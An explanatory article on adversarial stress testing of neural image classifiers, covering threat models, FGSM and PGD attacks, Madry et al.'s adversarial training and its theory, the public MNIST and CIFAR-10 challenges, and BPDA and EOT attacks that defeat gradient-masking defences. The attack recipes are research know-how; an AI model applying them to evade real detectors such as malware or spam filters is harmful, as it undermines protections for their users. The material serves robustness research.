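# Adversarial stress testing of neural classifiers after Madry et al. (2018)

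## What does an adversarial stress test of a classifier measure?

In an adversarial stress test of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, the tester searches for small changes to each test input that make the classifier err. The test measures how often the classifier still gives the right answer. Most of the research concerns images, but the same kind of test applies to malware detectors, spam filters and speech recognition. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the field its standard attack and its standard defence. People usually date the paper to 2018, when it appeared at the ICLR conference.

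*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, lists three reasons to run these tests: to defend against real attackers, to find the worst case in an unpredictable environment, and to measure the gap between machine and human perception. The test depends on the reason. Someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders without access to the model will set up a rather different search from someone looking for the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system.

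### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in a greyscale picture or three for each pixel in a colour one. A neural network classifier passes these numbers through several layers, which multiply them by numbers called weights and add the results, with a simple nonlinear function between layers. The last layer produces one score for each category, and the classifier picks the category with the highest score.

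Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so 90% on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1 and 10% gives about 2.3. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

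An attacker can apply the same calculus to the input by holding the weights fixed and differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels. The result, called the input gradient, gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network compute the whole gradient, so searching for damaging changes takes little computation.

The image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come up repeatedly. MNIST has 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and airplanes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs from the web, and most papers use a subset with 1,000 object categories and about 1.28 million training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues,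 *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that the classifier mislabels it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the usual illustration, a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly next to a copy that looks identical to a human but gets a different label.

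The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They took an image and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser that minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label. This method worked for every network and image they tried. They made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, classify altered versions of a random assortment of pictures as "ostrich".

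This was odd, because the same networks did well on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but lie close to nearly every image, as the rational numbers lie among the reals. They said they did not understand how often such inputs occur.

### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits can always succeed, for example by replacing the input image with a picture of something else. A test therefore needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

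An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), this means C(x_adv) ≠ y, where C is the classifier, x_adv the altered input and y the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label y\*, so that C(x_adv) = y\*. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. For example, the owner of a malware detector worries about malicious files classified as benign and may not care much about benign files classified as malicious.

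**Allowed changes and budget.** The usual rule is that the altered input must lie within a distance ε of the original. That ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until the tester says how to measure distance. Two measures dominate. For a change δ with components δ₁, δ₂, …,

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

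Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. (Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8.)

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit different changes to an image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. Of these two changes, an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows only the single-value change, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the faint change to the whole image.

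Setting a budget ε means assuming that changes of that size don't alter an image's true label. This assumption fails if ε is too large. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a solid grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

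Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel is invisible to a viewer but can be a large change in ℓ2 norm. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-based threat model is very limited, but defend it because it is precise and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Their argument seems right, but it justifies distrusting a classifier that fails the test much more than trusting one that passes.

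**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and works from the model's outputs or from a substitute model. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against the substitute and then tries them on the target. This works because different networks share many of their errors. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained small networks on each. They altered test images until one network misclassified all of them, with an average change of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on the 0-to-1 scale). A network with the same design, trained on the other half, misclassified only 5.9% of those images, but its error rose to 43% when the researchers magnified the changes to 0.1.

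Testers usually assume a white-box attacker, even where a real attacker would have less access to the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that the white-box setting permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. The assumption also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of security engineering that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Finally, the white-box case covers the weaker ones, since an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can.

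The threat model may also cap effort, for instance by limiting the number of queries a black-box attacker can send. Caps on computation are suspect because, as Carlini and colleagues remark, few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

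x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, so the attacker raises the value by the full budget ε where the loss increases with brightness and lowers it by ε where the loss decreases. The attacker then clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1.

A linear classifier shows why this does so much damage. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the attacker wants the score to go up. The best move within an ℓ∞ budget is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each input then contributes ε·|wᵢ|, all the contributions have the same sign, and the total shift is ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with weights of average size 0.01 and a budget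 of 8/255,

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

No single pixel changes visibly, and no single weight has much effect. But if a logistic function turns the score into a probability, a shift of 0.96 in the score can raise an image's probability from 38% to 62%, moving it across the decision boundary. For weights of the same size and the same ℓ∞ budget, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

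Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. This perturbation is large, but MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They concluded from this that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and that adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space rather than scattered pockets. Later evidence weakens the first half of that claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a straight path from an image crossed significantly more of the network's linear pieces in the FGSM direction than in a random direction, and that the original image and its adversarial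 version lay on different pieces. The sum above is therefore best read as proof that tiny changes can add up in high dimensions. At most, it partly explains why deep networks in particular fail.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack with a stated method and budget. Mądry and colleagues reported both for one CIFAR-10 network, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 throughout. Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, each like the single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and returns to the allowed region after each one.

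| Inputs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The rows use the same network and budget and differ only in the search for adversarial inputs. Accuracy under attack ranges from 86.0% down to 45.8%.

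Ideally, a stress test would measure true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under *every* permitted change. But an attack tries only one altered image, or a few thousand, out of an astronomical number. If the classifier mislabels any of them, it is not robust on that input, and anyone can confirm this by running it again. If it labels them all correctly, the input may be safe or the attack may have missed a harmful change, but the tester counts a success for the classifier either way. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one. The table shows that this network's true robust accuracy on those test images is at most 45.8%, but it gives no lower bound.

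*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) compares two estimates of a model's loss. The average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and more data makes it more accurate. The average loss under a particular attack tends to underestimate the true adversarial loss, and reducing that bias takes a better attack rather than more data. The paper uses the term "obscurity" for the gap between the true adversarial loss and the loss measured under that attack. The gap can be large. For PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, Uesato and colleagues reproduced a robust accuracy of 75% under the original style of evaluation, then reduced it to below 10% with a stronger search and the same budget.

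*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) pairs adversarial testing, which gives upper bounds on robustness, with formal verification, which gives lower bounds. Verification does this by proving that no permitted alteration of the input changes the classifier's answer, a property called certified robustness.

### Why random noise is a different test

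Adding random noise to test images is simpler than searching for changes that cause errors, but it can miss most of the errors that a search finds. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two methods on their MNIST networks, which misclassified about 2% of unmodified test images. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen by search, raised the error rate to 100%, while Gaussian noise of the same size raised it to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the networks still labelled about half of them correctly.

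The linear example explains most of this. When random noise moves each of the 3,072 inputs up or down by 8/255, the effects on the score mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the noise typically shifts the score by about 0.017, while an attacker can shift it by 0.96, which is √3,072, or roughly 55, times as much. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that, for linear classifiers in general, the random noise needed to change the label exceeds the smallest adversarial change by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a case with 2,500 inputs and puts this factor at 15 or more.

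However, if the attacker can choose the noise freely within a random 1% of the dimensions, the factor falls to 10 for images of any size. A change ten times as large as an imperceptible one may still be imperceptible.

A good result on random noise is weak evidence about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A strong attack that finds no errors is better evidence about random noise, since noise of the same size is then unlikely to cause errors either. This holds only within the region the attacker was allowed to search. Rain, blur and changes in lighting can all lie well outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and Wang and colleagues treat resistance to them as a separate property, corruption robustness, with its own benchmarks.

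## How do the 2018 attack and training method work?

Mądry and colleagues wrote the attack on a classifier and the training of a classifier as two halves of one problem:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an image, y is its true label and δ is a change to the image. S is the set of changes that the threat model permits, so for an ℓ∞ budget ε it contains every δ that moves no pixel value by more than ε. L is the loss of the network with weights θ on the changed image. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on that image, and an attack is a search for that change. E averages this worst loss over images and labels from the distribution D (in practice, over the training set) to give ρ(θ). The outer minimum is the smallest value of ρ(θ) over all weights, and training is the search for the weights that reach it.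 Ordinary training is the special case where S contains only δ = 0.

Work on min-max problems like this one in robust optimisation goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald around 1940. The formula also gives a single way to describe earlier work on adversarial examples. FGSM approximates the inner maximum in one step, and training on FGSM examples amounts to solving the whole problem using a linear approximation of the loss.

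The formula also gives the trainer a definite target, which is to bring the worst loss on each image below ln 2, about 0.69. The correct label then gets more than half of the probability under every permitted change, so no permitted attack on that image can succeed. However, nobody can compute the exact worst loss for a network of realistic size, and an attack gives only a lower bound on it.

A second difficulty is that the formula uses the loss as a substitute for the number of mistakes. It does so because a count of mistakes jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient gives no direction to move in. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that this substitution is safe for the trainer but not for the attacker. A low cross-entropy loss guarantees a correct label, but a high one does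 not guarantee a wrong label. For example, if a classifier with ten classes gives an image's correct class 11% and the other nine about 9.9% each, the loss is 2.2 and the label is still right. If it gives a second image's correct class 49% and a single wrong class 51%, the loss is only 0.7 but the label is wrong. An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the first image and miss the error in the second.

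Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise a margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, for each wrong class in turn. Training against this attacker on CIFAR-10 gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training but eliminated robust overfitting, a decline in robustness on test images as training goes on. So the mismatch is real, but it seems to have reduced the 2018 method's peak robustness only slightly.

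### Projected gradient descent

The attack that Mądry and colleagues used for the inner maximum, projected gradient descent or PGD, works as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every value in the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as it now stands.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
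4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and do the same for any value outside the legal brightness range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with x_t for the image after t steps and Π for the projection:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, both in units of 1/255, the random start might raise one pixel value by 3. If the gradient at this pixel stays positive, the first step brings the change to +5 and the second to +7. A third step would bring it to +9, which is over budget, so the projection sets it to +8. It stays there unless the gradient turns negative, in which case the next step takes it to +6. In a CIFAR-10 image, the other 3,071 values move at the same time, each in the direction given by the sign of its own gradient. The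 projection can handle them one by one because the ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, but the gradient at each pixel depends on all of them.

PGD differs from FGSM mainly in recomputing the gradient after each small step. This gains nothing against a linear or logistic regression model, where a single signed step of size ε is already the best possible ℓ∞ attack, as Haldar and Song (2023) confirm in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the direction that looked best at the original image may be a poor one a short distance away.

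Haldar and Song also analyse an idealised version of PGD that follows the gradient continuously instead of in steps. A value that reaches the edge of its range stops there while the rest keep moving, and the loss never falls along the path. With real PGD, the loss can fall because a step of fixed size can overshoot a peak.

The name "projected gradient descent" can be confusing because the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative of the loss. They credit the multi-step attack to earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, but they added the random start and, more importantly, argued that this attack was good enough to train against.

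### The training loop

Adversarial training puts the attack inside ordinary training:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image in the batch.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and the true labels.
4. Move the weights against that gradient, throw the altered images away and draw the next batch.

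The network trains on the altered images instead of the originals. Each image appears many times during training, with a new random start each time, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running PGD from several starts per batch.

The attack adds a lot of computation to training. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as much computation as a whole update in ordinary training. Mucsányi and colleagues count T + 1 such pairs of passes per batch for an attack of T steps, T to find the adversarial examples and one to update the weights. A seven-step attack therefore requires eight pairs per batch, compared with one in ordinary training, and a 40-step attack requires 41. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), seven-step training of the large CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one Titan X graphics card. Running the finished classifier takes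 no extra computation.

Much of the later work has tried to make training stronger and less computationally intensive, but the objective is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the 2017 min-max formula, with a version of the training that computes the image and weight gradients in the same backward pass.

### Danskin's theorem

The weight update in the loop treats the altered image as fixed, even though the worst change to an image depends on the weights being updated. This assumption needs some justification.

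John Danskin's theorem of 1967 says when that is allowed. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image under the change δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over all permitted δ. Suppose that g is differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously, and that the permitted set is compact, as an ℓ∞ box is. If exactly one change δ\* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ\*)

The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the network's weights equals the gradient of the loss on the worst altered image. The trainer can therefore find that image, treat it as an ordinary training image and update the weights as usual.

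Two of the assumptions fail in practice. The loss isn't smooth, because networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling units, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, and both put kinks in the loss. PGD also stops at a local maximum instead of finding an exact maximiser.

Mądry and colleagues address both problems. The kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should practically never land on one. They handle inexact maximisers by shrinking the permitted set to a region where the local maximum is also the global one. The theorem applies within that region, so the update makes progress against an attacker who stays inside it, but this offers little assurance about an attacker who goes elsewhere in the box. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly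 apply and justifies adversarial training by how well it works in practice.

In a more serious objection, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample to a corollary stated by Mądry and colleagues. According to the corollary, if a change to the input attains the maximum loss, moving the model's weights against the loss gradient at that change lowers the worst-case loss, unless the gradient is zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* shows that this can fail when several changes tie for worst.

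Training on one worst-case attack can raise the worst-case loss when another attack is equally damaging. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, both currently 0, and the attacker can choose only between two changes, A and B. The loss is 1 + 2u + v under A and 1 − u + v under B, so both are worst cases with a loss of 1. Training on A alone moves the weights against A's gradient, which is (2, 1). With a step size of 0.1, this gives u = −0.2 and v = −0.1. The loss under A drops to 0.5, but the loss under B, now the worst case, rises to 1.1. A smaller step size shrinks this increase but doesn't remove it. Lowering v alone by 0.1 would instead reduce both losses to 0.9.

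The original proof contains an error. Madry et al. showed that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and inferred that a step in the opposite direction lowers it, but both steps can raise the loss at a kink, where it is not differentiable.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that a training update can therefore make a network less sensitive to one adversarial example but more sensitive to others built from the same input. Latorre and colleagues propose combining the gradients of several adversarial examples. In the toy case, a third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's is (0, 1), the direction that lowers both losses. This agrees with the general form of the theorem, which uses the gradients at all the maximisers and which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states for convex functions.

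Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties are probably common, given the experiment described below, and an update of ordinary size can do the same harm near a tie. When Latorre and colleagues tried their corrected method on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training. However, plain PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a common rescaling of the values between layers), and they say current theory can't explain why.

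Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat training as a game in which the attacker and trainer take turns making their best response to each other. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a single equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. *Inexact Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization and Applications* (2025) still describes the usual way of solving such problems as lacking theoretical guarantees.

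The evidence that the loop works is therefore empirical. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which shows that the loop reduces the loss PGD finds. It doesn't show whether PGD finds nearly the worst loss, which Mądry and colleagues investigated in an experiment.

### The loss-landscape experiment

The loss as a function of the image has many local maxima, and earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was intractable. Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each image until the loss stopped rising, and compared where the runs ended. They did this on both normally and adversarially trained networks.

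For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers, and this band was much lower for the adversarially trained networks. The runs' endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the box, at angles close to 90°. Along a straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The box therefore seems to contain a great many separate local maxima with nearly equal loss.

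They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better maxima than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand every such "first-order" attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it. Since nearly all deep learning uses first-order methods, they considered first-order attackers a natural class to defend against.

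The experiment cannot exclude a few isolated maxima with much higher loss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If each random start has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a particular peak, 100,000 starts will all miss it 37% of the time. Random starts also sample a high-dimensional box very thinly. A region that spans half the permitted range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image fills only 1 part in 2^3072 of the box, or roughly 1 in 10^925. A uniform random start will practically never land there, so PGD can find a peak in that region only if a path from outside leads into it.

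Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) later showed that the choice of starting points does matter. They chose points that produced varied outputs from the network, whereas the usual method spreads them evenly over the input box. With these starting points, existing attacks lowered the accuracy of recently proposed defences by 1–17%.

The experiment also has narrower limits. It used a small sample of only ten images. It measured cross-entropy, and as the ten-class example showed, the input with the highest loss can still get the right label. It also covered only networks that the team had trained themselves. A defence built in some other way may have a loss landscape on which PGD gets stuck immediately, and the concentration of losses on these networks does not rule that out.

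### Network size and weak training attacks

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem is no use if the smallest achievable worst-case loss is still large. That minimum depends on the network. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes around the data points, not just the points themselves, which can take a much more complicated boundary than an ordinary classifier needs.

To test this on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights called filters across the image. It had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and they kept doubling its size. Ordinary training gave an accurate classifier even at small sizes, but with PGD training at ε = 0.3, the small networks assigned every image to the same class. Such a classifier is perfectly robust, since no change to the input alters its answer, but it is useless. As the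 networks grew, the loss on the adversarial examples used in training fell.

On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. (2018) compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times wider, training each in three ways. The figures show the share of the 10,000 test images that each network labelled correctly. The white-box attacks used ε = 8/255.

| Network and training | Unmodified | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
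|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, on FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, on PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, on FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, on PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

In the table, the wide network trained on FGSM examples labels 95.1% of FGSM-altered images correctly, which is more than it gets right on unmodified images, but it fails on every image under PGD. A tester who had used only FGSM would have ranked this network first, although it is the worst defence in the table. FGSM produces a very restricted set of changes, and the network overfits to them. Mądry and colleagues found that this happens at large budgets. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear within the box that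 FGSM and PGD produce similar images, and FGSM is then a reasonable attack to train on.

The evidence that larger networks are more robust is weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. With PGD training, the wide network was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one on unmodified images, but only 2.1 points more accurate under 20-step PGD. The extra capacity mainly helped recover accuracy on unmodified images that was lost through adversarial training.

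Widening the network improved its resistance to transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues generated seven-step PGD examples on one PGD-trained network and tested them on an independently trained copy. The standard network classified 57.7% of them correctly, and the wide network 64.2%. Training against a stronger attack also made adversarial examples transfer less well between networks.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

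For MNIST the team used a network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, and trained it at ε = 0.3 with 40 PGD steps of 0.01. With ordinary training the same architecture reached 99.2% on unmodified images and 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained network did far better, and its results depended noticeably on how hard the attacker tried:

| PGD steps | Runs per image | Correct |
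|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 98.8% |
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

An attack with several runs per image succeeds if any one of them does. At 100 steps, using twenty runs instead of one lowered the network's accuracy by about 2.5 points. So even where final losses cluster tightly, the small differences between them can determine whether an image near the decision boundary gets the right label. The number of steps also matters. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, but its permitted range is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one end of that range cannot reach the other.

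For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 8/255 with seven steps of 2/255. Their hardest test used 20 steps of the same size and left the wide network at 45.8% accuracy. Other PGD settings did not lower the figure significantly, and an attack using a different loss function, from Carlini and Wagner, left 46.8%. They called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory". Stronger test suites later brought the PGD figure down a little further.

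The MNIST network is small enough to inspect, and its weights suggest part of the reason MNIST went so much better, despite a perturbation budget almost ten times as large. The network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter only rescales the image, but together with the ReLU unit after it, it sets every pixel below a threshold brightness to zero. If an attack raises a black background pixel by 0.3 and the threshold is 0.4, the later layers still receive zero.

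Thresholding works because MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white. Colour photographs have no empty gap between dark and light where a threshold could go. Thresholding doesn't explain the whole result, though. When the team built these features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. The thresholds also suit the ℓ∞ norm in particular. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy against ℓ2 changes as well, but later attacks under other norms reduced accuracy much further.

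### The public challenges

Mądry and colleagues invited outsiders to test these results. *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the rules. The team published the training code and the architecture of a robust MNIST network but kept its weights secret. They also published a cryptographic digest of the weights file so that anyone could later check that the model had not changed. An entry consisted of the 10,000 test images, altered by at most 0.3 per pixel, and its score was the network's accuracy on them. A parallel contest, *CIFAR10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), used the wide network and a budget of 8/255.

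Outsiders had limited success while the weights were secret. The organisers' best transfer attack had left the MNIST network with 96.08% accuracy. By the close in October 2017, the best entry, AdvGAN, had lowered this to 92.76%. AdvGAN trains a second network to generate the changes. On CIFAR-10, no outside entry on the leaderboard lowered accuracy below the organisers' starting figure of 63.39%.

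The team then released the model weights, in October 2017 for MNIST and in December for CIFAR-10, and opened leaderboards for white-box attacks. The leaderboards are a better test of the first-order conjecture because attackers had full access to the models and, on MNIST, more than four years to try. The organisers' first MNIST entry, 100-step PGD with 50 restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Twelve later entries beat it, and the best, Guided Local Attack, reduced accuracy to 88.00% in August 2021. The organisers stopped taking submissions in May 2022. On CIFAR-10, the first entry, a single 20-step PGD run, reduced accuracy to 47.04%. Using ten restarts lowered that to 45.21%, and by August 2018 the leading attack had lowered it to 44.71%.

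For these two networks, the conjecture held up fairly well, though not exactly. On MNIST, nearly four years of attempts to beat PGD lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the leading attack lowered it by a further 2.3 points, and ten restarts of PGD were enough for 1.8 of them. The gap on MNIST means that 50 restarts of PGD missed a harmful change for at least 162 of the 10,000 images. PGD itself found more errors when it used the better starting points of Tashiro and colleagues, which lowered accuracy to 88.13%. Square Attack lowered it to 88.25% without using gradients. The conjecture covers only attackers who use gradients, so Square Attack's result does not refute it, but it shows that withstanding 50 restarts of PGD did not guarantee robustness against an attacker with less information.

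## Why did defences that passed their own tests fail under later attacks?

A network can withstand PGD without being robust, because PGD works only if the input gradient points towards higher loss. Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the simple example of an undefended network whose output scores are rounded very finely. The rounded scores are constant over tiny regions of the input space, so the gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, and PGD never leaves its starting point. The network labels images almost exactly as before and is just as vulnerable. An attacker could still find a direction that raises the loss by trying slightly larger changes to the input and comparing the scores.

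Many published defences mask the model's gradients, and masking can also arise by accident during training. This probably happened to the CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples, which failed completely under PGD.

### Three kinds of broken gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine ICLR 2018 papers, including Madry et al., that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen.

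Some defences shatter the gradient by including a step that has no derivative, or a misleading one. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually don't change the code, and when they do, it changes abruptly, so ordinary PGD has no useful gradient to follow.

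The remedy is an approximation on the backward pass, known as BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attacker runs the real network forwards on the current image, with the awkward step included. When computing the gradient, the attacker swaps that step for a smooth function that resembles it, which for thermometer encoding is a gradual ramp above each threshold. If the step is a preprocessor g that returns nearly the same image, as JPEG compression does, the substitute can simply be the identity function:

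∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but over many steps the errors matter little. The smooth function has to replace the original only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on the forward pass too, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed entirely against PixelDefend.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had been trained only against a weak attack developed with the encoding. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from over 60% to 0% for a set of defences that compress or rebuild the image before classifying it.

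Randomised defences cause a different problem. If the network changes at random each time it runs, the gradient from one run reflects that run's random choices as well as the image. One defence resized and padded each ImageNet picture at random. Its designers' strongest attack left the network correct on 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". The remedy, expectation over transformation or EOT, needs only a sample of them. The attacker runs the network several times with fresh randomness t₁, …, tₙ and averages the gradients:

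∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

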